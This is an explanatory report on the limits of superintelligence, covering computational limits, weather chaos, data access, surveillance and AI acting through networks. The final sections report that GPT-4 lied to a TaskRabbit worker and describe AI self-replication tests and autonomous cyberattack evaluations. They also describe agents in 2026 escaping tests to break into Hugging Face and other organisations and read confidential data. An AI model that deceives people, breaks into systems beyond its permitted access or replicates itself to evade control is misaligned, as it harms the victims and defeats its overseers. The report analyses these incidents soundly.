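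For many important problems, nobody has proved that exponential growth in the number of steps is unavoidable. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, it is unavoidable for a standard type of logic puzzle. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of the hypothesis that AI systems produced in 2026. If one of these holds up, exact solutions to some problems will take far fewer steps than computer scientists had assumed. For chess on ever larger boards, however, computer scientists have proved that exponential growth is unavoidable.

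### Winning at chess and Go without solving them

Solving a game means finding out who wins, or whether it is a draw, if both sides play perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers in 2007, showing that it is a draw. Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and the ultimate laptop would need more than 10^119 seconds to look at each one once. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A proof might skip most positions, as Schaeffer's did, but nobody knows of one for Go.

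AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It used one neural network to pick out a few promising moves and another to estimate which side was ahead, so it had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. A program can beat people without playing perfectly, as long as it makes fewer serious mistakes than they do.

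The same holds for most useful work. A delivery company gains almost as much from a route within one per cent of the shortest as from the shortest one. Theorems about how hard problems are to solve usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation.

Encryption is an exception, because its designers try to make every case hard and a nearly correct key is useless. The ultimate laptop would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try every 256-bit key. A superintelligence might still get in through a software bug or a stolen password, or find a mathematical shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists.

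### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error δ, then after time t the error is about δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can accept. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and that the initial error is a hundredth of what the user can accept. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend this to about 33 days, only 20 more, because a thousand is about ten doublings. To forecast a year further ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10^55 times better. A more intelligent forecaster could measure better and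 build a better model, but neither would change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

By this formula, forecasts could reach any distance into the future if measurements were accurate enough. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. As instruments improve, the remaining errors are in smaller features and take less time to spread. If one improvement added four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. In Lorenz's model, the limit was about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

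In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) described how errors in the smallest weather features reach full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they have caused errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed in the larger patterns, and these larger-scale errors then double every three days. Critics questioned the simplified equations of the 1969 model, but more detailed simulations have produced similar limits on forecasting, of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

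In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested this limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, optimized over a longer period, practical skill lasted 27.5 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, which would mean the traditional limit is too short.

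Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires data on the later weather. The adjusted starting conditions also cut the error of four-day forecasts by only 21 per cent in another model, Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's faults rather than bringing the starting conditions closer to the true state of the atmosphere.

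A deeper problem is that these models lack the process Lorenz described, in which tiny errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not show this rapid growth. The one-hour version showed roughly this kind of growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce the fast early growth poorly. However, they tested only one starting date, and the failure was clearest in one of their four models.

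GraphCast also lacks fast-growing small errors, as Vonich and Hakim's own tests showed, so an experiment in it is weak evidence that such errors do not matter in the real atmosphere. Lorenz's limit remains the better-supported view, though nobody has proved it for the real atmosphere.

Chaos also leaves a great deal predictable. Astronomers calculate eclipses centuries ahead. Lorenz thought that slow changes, such as those in sea temperature, might let forecasters say whether a season will be warmer than usual, even though they could not forecast its individual days. And a system that can keep measuring and correcting needs less foresight. For example, a pilot can land safely in gusty wind by responding to each gust without predicting it.

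### Predicting people's lives

The best-known test of how well computers can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth around 2000. Researchers received data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The organizers released the outcomes for half of the families so that teams could train their models, and kept 1,591 families for the final test (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023).

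All 160 teams did poorly. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The best models scored about 0.2 for several outcomes, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). They only modestly beat a simple formula that used four variables chosen by an expert.

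Researchers disagree about why. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. *Predictability of Complex Systems* points to chance events between the last survey and the outcome, and to noisy measurements of the outcomes. The score can also mislead. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* argues that R² values are hard to compare between rare and common events, and only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted.

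Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested whether the organizers had picked six unusually hard outcomes. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate models usually added little to a very simple method. A bad choice of outcomes is therefore an unlikely explanation for the earlier poor predictions. But Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and, so far, data from only 2,121 families. A system with millions of people's medical records, messages and bank transactions might predict much better. Neither study can show how much better, and neither establishes a limit for every intelligence.

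### When people react to a forecast

People react to forecasts, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong. Suppose that 100 people each go to a bar only if the published forecast is for fewer than 60 visitors. A forecast below 60 brings all 100, and a forecast of 60 or more brings nobody. Every possible published forecast is therefore wrong, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is or how much it knows about the 100 people. The economist W. Brian Arthur described a richer version of this problem in 1994.

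Such cases require people to react suddenly. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that if people adjust gradually, a forecaster can often find a numerical forecast that comes true even after it is published. A forecaster can also keep its prediction secret, but once it acts on the prediction, others may notice and respond.

Opponents can choose their moves to limit how often even a superintelligence wins. In a game where one player hides a coin as heads or tails and the other guesses, a player who chooses at random will win half the rounds on average, whoever the opponent is. Noughts and crosses is a draw for anyone who plays it properly. Most real contests leave more room for skill, but opponents can improve as well. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to use much more AI as it gets cheaper. How much control a system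 could gain over others therefore depends on its lead over rivals with similar tools, which may be far smaller than its lead over people without AI.

Opponents can also look for weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs, which was far stronger than he was in ordinary play. He exploited a blind spot in the program, using a trick that another program had discovered.

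### Which claims the limits refute

Literal omniscience is impossible because a system cannot store a complete description of the world it belongs to, answer every question about programs, or publish a correct forecast of how many people will visit that bar. Literal omnipotence is also impossible. As Genewein and colleagues note, some arrangements of matter cannot be built with a finite amount of energy. A system also cannot reliably win a fair guessing game against a random opponent, and the finite speed of light prevents it from acting everywhere instantly.

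These limits are not evidence against the weak claims about ability, data, reach and speed. A superintelligence only has to outperform groups of human experts, who face the same limits. Genewein and colleagues add that we can infer little from the known limits about whether it could reach any specific goal.

The limits do restrict how large a superintelligence's advantage could be in some fields. If weather is unpredictable beyond two or three weeks, and today's best models are useful for nine or ten days, then even a perfect forecaster could forecast only about twice as far ahead. No comparable limit is known in mathematics. Gödel's theorem puts some statements out of reach, but there are infinitely many provable theorems that nobody has found.

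## How much of the world's data could one system reach and use?

Most work outside mathematics depends on recorded facts about the world. How many of those facts one system could use depends largely on where the data are stored and who controls them.

### Five layers of data

The public web that search engines index is the easiest part of the world's data to reach. *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated 2024), estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text. Tokens are the units in which language models read, usually pieces of words, and each takes up about four bytes. The estimate is based on about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. The range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, mainly because the number of pages is so uncertain. Much of this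 text is repetitive or useless. After adjusting for quality, and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

Other material is public but hard to collect, such as posts inside apps, pages that require registration, and databases that show a record only when someone asks for it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on the whole web, indexed or not, by working out how much internet users write each year and adding up the years. Their total was 3,100 trillion tokens, about six times the indexed web, though it includes some private text. They also estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion.

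A third layer is private data that a company or government holds and could grant access to, such as emails, medical files, bank records and company documents. Its total size is very uncertain. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that there are about 20 trillion tokens of private computer code, compared with 0.78 trillion of public code. If other professional work is similar, most of its written record is private.

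Encrypted and offline data are harder still to reach. They include messages that only the sender and recipient can read, paper archives, and files on computers that aren't connected to a network. No good measure of this data exists, but the number of people offline gives some idea of what is missing from the internet. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries, 93 per cent of people use it, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. A system that learned about humanity from the internet would therefore have much less information about the poorest people, although they do appear in censuses and phone companies' records.

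Finally, most of what happens is never recorded. Nobody writes down most conversations, how a welder judges a joint, or the condition of the soil in most fields. Much of the data that is recorded soon disappears. Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reports an estimate by the market research firm IDC that less than 2 per cent of the new data of 2020 survived into 2021. To use the rest, a system would have had to capture it at the time.

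### Training, retrieval and live access

A model can use data in three ways. During training, data change the model's adjustable numbers, but the model does not keep a copy of the text. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text. The largest version has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up less than one terabyte. No known method can compress ordinary text that much without losing detail, so the model retains general patterns and often-repeated passages but loses most of the rest. It also has no information about events after its training data end.

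In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents while the model is running and puts the results into the model's working memory, where the model can quote them exactly. This makes recent and obscure facts available, but only if the system searches for the right thing. Working memory is also small compared with the web. A working memory of a million tokens can hold about one part in 500 million of the indexed web at a time.

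Live feeds, such as cameras, card payments and sensors, supply data about events as they happen. A system can use them to find where a lorry is now, which it cannot do from its training or by searching old documents. Somebody has to install the sensor, pay for the connection and give the system access. The system then has to process the feed continuously or miss part of it.

A claim that an AI system "has" certain data can mean that it was trained on the data, can open stored records, or receives live readings. Training on medical textbooks does not give a model the contents of a particular patient's file, and a model that can open the file may still have no access to the patient's bedside monitor.

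### What AI systems can already open

The leading AI assistants of 2026 can search the web. They can also read a user's email, calendar and files through connectors, which the user sets up by logging in to each service and authorizing the assistant to use it. Anthropic published a common standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025.

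A connector normally gives an assistant access only to what its user is allowed to see. One copy of a model may therefore be reading a law firm's contracts while another copy cannot open them. Across all its users, a popular assistant reads an enormous range of private material, but no single copy has access to all of it unless the company running the assistant pools the data.

Cloud hosting brings even more data close to AI. Many businesses and governments store their records on computers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, those three companies, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Moving a customer's records to AI chips would often be technically easy, but contracts usually forbid the host from using the records for its own purposes, and some customers keep the encryption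 keys themselves.

Laws and website owners also limit what data a system can use. The European Union's data protection regulation generally requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data and restricts reusing that data for new purposes. Copyright can make text expensive to use even when a system can read it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Website owners can also block AI companies while still letting people in. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025. Reddit instead sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

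These barriers depend on human decisions, so they can change. A government could order companies to hand over their records, and voters could make such orders illegal. Strong encryption is different because nobody can grant access without the key. But the recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an assistant that the recipient allows to see the screen can read it then. Encryption also often doesn't hide who contacted whom and when.

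### Could one system read everything?

Suppose that all these barriers vanished and every byte were available. Whether one system could read it all is then a question of arithmetic:

Time = (bytes ÷ bytes per token × 2 × active parameters) ÷ useful operations per second

Active parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model uses to process each token. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is where the 2 comes from. The calculation needs four assumptions:

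- **Data.** IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, puts the data generated in 2025 at 6.9 petabytes per second. Over a year that is about 218 zettabytes, or 2.2 × 10^23 bytes.
- **Tokens.** At four bytes per token, these bytes make 5.4 × 10^22 tokens.
- **Model.** A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 1.1 × 10^34 in total.
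- **Chips.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed and do nothing else, they perform 6 × 10^21 useful operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^29 a year.

Reading one year's data would take about 58,000 years. To keep up with new data, the system would need 58,000 times as many chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the existing chips at over 10 gigawatts, so the larger number would use about 30 times as much energy as humanity does now. These estimates are slightly low because they leave out the extra work that long documents require and the network that would carry the data to the chips.

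IDC's figure may be much too high for this purpose, because it includes copies and comes from a presentation that advertises an IDC product. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that internet users' traffic in 2025 was 7.3 zettabytes on fixed networks and 1.5 on mobile ones, together about 4 per cent of IDC's total. The two figures measure different things, since a camera that records to its own disk generates data but no internet traffic. Even the smaller amount would take the system more than two thousand years to read. The answer changes completely only if the system reads text alone.

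| What the system reads | Tokens | Time on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| All data generated in 2025 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 58,000 years |
| The one-tenth that is original, according to Larini | 5.4 × 10^21 | 5,800 years |
| Internet users' traffic in 2025 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 2,300 years |
| All text on the web | 3.1 × 10^15 | 29 hours |
| Text that people uploaded in 2024 | 1.8 to 5 × 10^14 | 2 to 5 hours |

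Text takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, everything people wrote on the internet in 2024 comes to at most 2 petabytes, which is less than a third of a second of data at IDC's rate. Most of the other bytes are video or duplicates.

Four bytes per token is also a poor conversion rate for video. At that rate, one second of high-definition video, at five megabits, makes about 156,000 tokens. A model that looks at one frame a second and uses 250 tokens per frame takes in about 1/600 as many. If all the data were video, the 58,000 years would shrink to about 90. Skipping duplicates would reduce that to nine years, and also using a model a tenth of the size would reduce it to less than one. So the world's AI chips could perhaps skim all the original data. However, the system would first have to find out which tenth is original, and it would miss a great deal by looking at only one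 frame a second.

No single organization has all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. With that many, reading all the text on the web would take about 11 days. These times are also getting shorter. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while Larini expects the rate at which data are generated to grow only two and a half times between 2025 and 2029.

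One system therefore could not have all the world's data, even with permission to use it. But AI systems can already train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A person who read for eight hours a day for 60 years would get through roughly 3 billion tokens, and Llama 3's training text was more than 4,000 times as long.

### Inference and new measurement

A superintelligence might not need all the data, because a good reasoner can infer a lot from a little. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

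People can learn from far less text than current models need. Educating Silicon estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by age 20, while Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because they also learn by seeing and touching, and evolution shaped their brains. Inference can even replace observation. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

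But the method also failed Le Verrier. In 1859 he inferred another planet, which he called Vulcan, from irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein explained the irregularities in 1915 with general relativity. The data on Mercury's orbit fitted both an unseen planet and a new theory of gravity, so astronomers needed further observations to decide between them. Yudkowsky's claim is consistent with this, since he says only that the theory would be among the hypotheses, and listing the right hypothesis is much easier than knowing that it is right.

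Information theory makes the limit precise. Let X be the fact that a system wants to know, Y all the data it has, and Z anything it calculates from Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information, in bits, that Y carries about X. No calculation can increase it. If Y contains nothing about how a coin landed in a sealed box, the best possible reasoner will still guess right only half the time. A better reasoner gains most where the data already contain the answer and nobody has found it.

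Heylighen (2026), who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that computation alone cannot produce anything close to omniscience. He argues that AI improved so fast recently because it absorbed knowledge that people had gathered over thousands of years of observing and testing. It has now absorbed most of this knowledge, so he expects diminishing returns from more training on the same material. He accepts that AI could find patterns that people have missed, such as the molecular causes of different cancers, but only in good data. Crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but not which person will commit which crime at what moment, because no reliable record exists of the feelings and circumstances that lead to it. He argues that new data of this kind have to come from people, instruments and robots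 interacting with the world, and that no AI system can do all of that on its own.

He is right that reasoning cannot replace missing measurements. His claim that AI has already absorbed most human knowledge is much weaker, because much of that knowledge is in private files or has never been written down. It is also unclear why an AI system could not take new measurements by operating laboratory equipment or hiring people to do so. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may overcome a shortage of good training data by having AI systems generate their own by interacting with simulations and the real world. A simulation can reveal consequences nobody had worked out, but it contains only the facts and rules its makers put into it. Interacting with the real world means taking new measurements, which can be slow.

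AlphaFold shows that inference can replace some measurements but also depends on earlier ones. Its predictions of protein shapes often save months of laboratory work, but its developers trained it on about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

### The experience of mass surveillance

Governments have collected far more information than they could understand. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. Its surviving files fill 111 kilometres of shelves, but the government still collapsed that year.

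AI would make such an archive easy to read. At 10,000 pages per metre of shelf and 500 tokens per page, the files contain about 550 billion tokens. With the same model and speed as before, a thousand H100s could read them in just over three days. A system could then connect reports from different towns that no officer ever saw together. It could not tell from the files alone whether an informant had invented a story, unless other records contradicted the story. Faster reading also would not have solved all of the Stasi's problems. Its reports in 1989 described widespread discontent, but the country's leaders failed to respond in time.

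The United States had a clearer case in 2001 of collecting messages but not reading them in time. On 10 September, its National Security Agency intercepted two messages in Arabic that said, in effect, that something would begin the next day. Analysts translated them on 12 September, the day after the 9/11 attacks. Today's AI could translate them within seconds. But the messages named no target or method, and the agency collected many other vague threats that came to nothing.

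Rare events make this problem worse. Suppose 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning attacks, and a system detects 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged will be a plotter. For half of them to be plotters, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000. Better AI could get closer to that, but only if plotters' data differ from everyone else's. A US government oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

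AI changes surveillance more when a government wants to follow people it has already chosen, or to spot something easy to recognize. Processing one frame a second from each of a billion cameras, at 250 tokens a frame, would take about eight times the world's AI chips with the 100-billion-parameter model. A model a hundredth of that size would need less than a tenth of the world's chips. It might be good enough to follow a particular car across a city, which once took a team of officers, even if it couldn't infer why the driver was making the journey.

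## How far can an AI system act through computer networks?

An AI system can act through a network only if somebody gives it access or it breaks in. People often let a system read data without letting it change anything. For example, an assistant may be able to open a bank statement but not make a payment, and a hospital may let a model read patients' files but not prescribe drugs.

### Acting with permission

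AI agents in 2026 can fill in web forms, send messages, write and run programs, and pay for things. Companies will make, deliver or repair almost anything for a customer who orders online, so an agent with an email address and a way to pay can have effects in the physical world.

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices and looked for suppliers. It had no body, but it could get physical work done by asking employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to restock the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude let customers talk it into discounts.

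An agent can also hire strangers. In a 2023 test by the research group now called METR, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA that it could not solve itself, and it lied about why it needed help. A researcher had to operate the website for GPT-4, but today's agents can operate websites on their own.

Organizations limit this kind of access by having people check important actions. In 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's systems to send 35 payment orders, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank blocked 30 of them, and another bank stopped a $20 million transfer because of a spelling mistake. The thieves still got $81 million. An attacker can also deceive the person who does the checking. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with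 AI-generated fakes of colleagues.

### Machinery and isolated networks

Industrial control systems are the computers that run pumps, power switches and production lines. There is no reliable figure for the share that can be reached over the internet. Censys, which scans the internet, found about 145,000 exposed control-system services across 175 countries in 2024. That count leaves out the many machines connected to the internet indirectly, through an office network. It also includes some systems that only heat a building, and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

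Isolated networks are harder to reach, but they can still be attacked. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at a plant in Iran whose control network was not connected to the internet. Somebody had to carry it in, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. It also spread to about 100,000 other computers but did almost no damage there, because those computers did not control the kind of equipment it targeted.

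Many machines can also run without their computers. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

Some devices have no network connection and no one willing to carry data to them, which rules out the strong claim about reach but not the weak one. Two well-known failures show how easily even a simple program can affect large numbers of connected computers in many countries.

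### Slammer and CrowdStrike

On 25 January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began spreading among machines that ran Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That was more than 75,000 machines, according to SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego. The worm was only 376 bytes long (Kristoff, *Remembering SQL Slammer*), about as much data as 65 words of English.

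At the initial rate, one copy would have become 75,000 in just over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The spread slowed because the copies clogged the networks. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but Paxson, Savage and colleagues report that it spread too fast for people to respond and disrupted banks, transport and government offices.

The second failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike could affect so many machines because its customers had allowed it to update software that runs in the core of the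 operating system.

Both failures had worldwide effects within minutes or hours, though neither program had any intelligence. Each needed only a flaw or a supplier that many computers shared. But crashing a computer is much easier than controlling it. Slammer did the same thing to every machine it reached, whether the machine belonged to a bank or a school. The CrowdStrike update made machines unusable for everyone, including anyone trying to control them. An intruder who wants selective control has to find out what each machine does and send it suitable instructions.

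Lasting control is harder still, because the intruder must also stay hidden or survive the response. People noticed the Slammer worm and the faulty CrowdStrike update immediately. Slammer existed only in working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, and network operators had it under control within hours. Recovery from the CrowdStrike update took longer. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless their organization could automate the work. Still, CrowdStrike said after six days that about 97 per cent of the affected systems were working again.

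Differences in software also limited the damage. In January 2003, Slammer infected fewer than one in 2,000 of the internet's roughly 172 million host computers. The CrowdStrike update did not affect Macs. An intelligent attacker could overcome this limit by finding a different flaw in each product, which no simple worm can do.

### Tests of AI as an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. One network, "The Last Ones", represents a small company. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

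AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. That version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks were weakly protected, nobody was defending them, and the models began with access to them.

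AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

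The model succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which means its true success rate there is very probably above 78 per cent. But every run attacked the same small network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other networks. The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security staff were watching, some standard Windows protections were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

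AISI nonetheless calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since a larger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. However, the findings could overestimate how well the models would do against a well-defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the findings are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. It considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

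Other evaluators got more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests models commercially, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none at the highest level. The consulting firm Booz Allen had several models attack a defended network without supporting software, and only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

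### Could a system copy itself?

An AI system that could set up copies of itself on other computers would be harder to switch off. AISI has tested the skills this would require separately. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues at AISI divided them into four groups:

- getting money and computing power
- copying a model's adjustable numbers out of its developer's systems
- starting the copy on new computers
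- keeping it running for a long time

Black and colleagues tested AI models' ability to replicate themselves with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine families. The models had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up lasting copies of themselves. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

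Allowing ten tries is generous, because a failed attempt outside a laboratory may alert someone. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and its successors are much better at related tasks, so its failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

A copy would also need somewhere to run. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of fast memory. About 13 H100 chips together have that much, while an ordinary office computer may have 16 gigabytes. Splitting the model among hacked office computers would make it extremely slow, so even millions of them would be of little use for running it. The model could stay in a data centre and send them instructions, but then the data centre's operator could cut it off.

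This is less of a safeguard with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on rented chips, and nobody can recall every copy once a developer has published one. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC now puts the gap in cyber ability at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models to match the two Astra models during 2027.

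### When agents reached real organizations

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI could have cut off its agents at any time, but according to its incident report, it only discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

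Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that software from one of the models had run on 15 outside systems. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reported that by mid-October Anthropic had disclosed at least four such incidents and OpenAI had apologized for one of its agents hacking an Australian government website. Meta has reported similar cases.

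In a small number of AISI's own test runs, agents with internet access acted against real people in ways their task did not allow. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor the agents in real time. AISI had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

The Indian cases give the strongest reason not to rely on victims to notice an intrusion. On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI developers had told it about models that reached Indian organizations' live systems during tests and read confidential records. The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that none of the organizations had noticed. The developers discovered the intrusions by reviewing their own records and then reported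 them, whereas a criminal running the same kind of agent would not have reported them. An official said the damage was fairly limited because of those reviews, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

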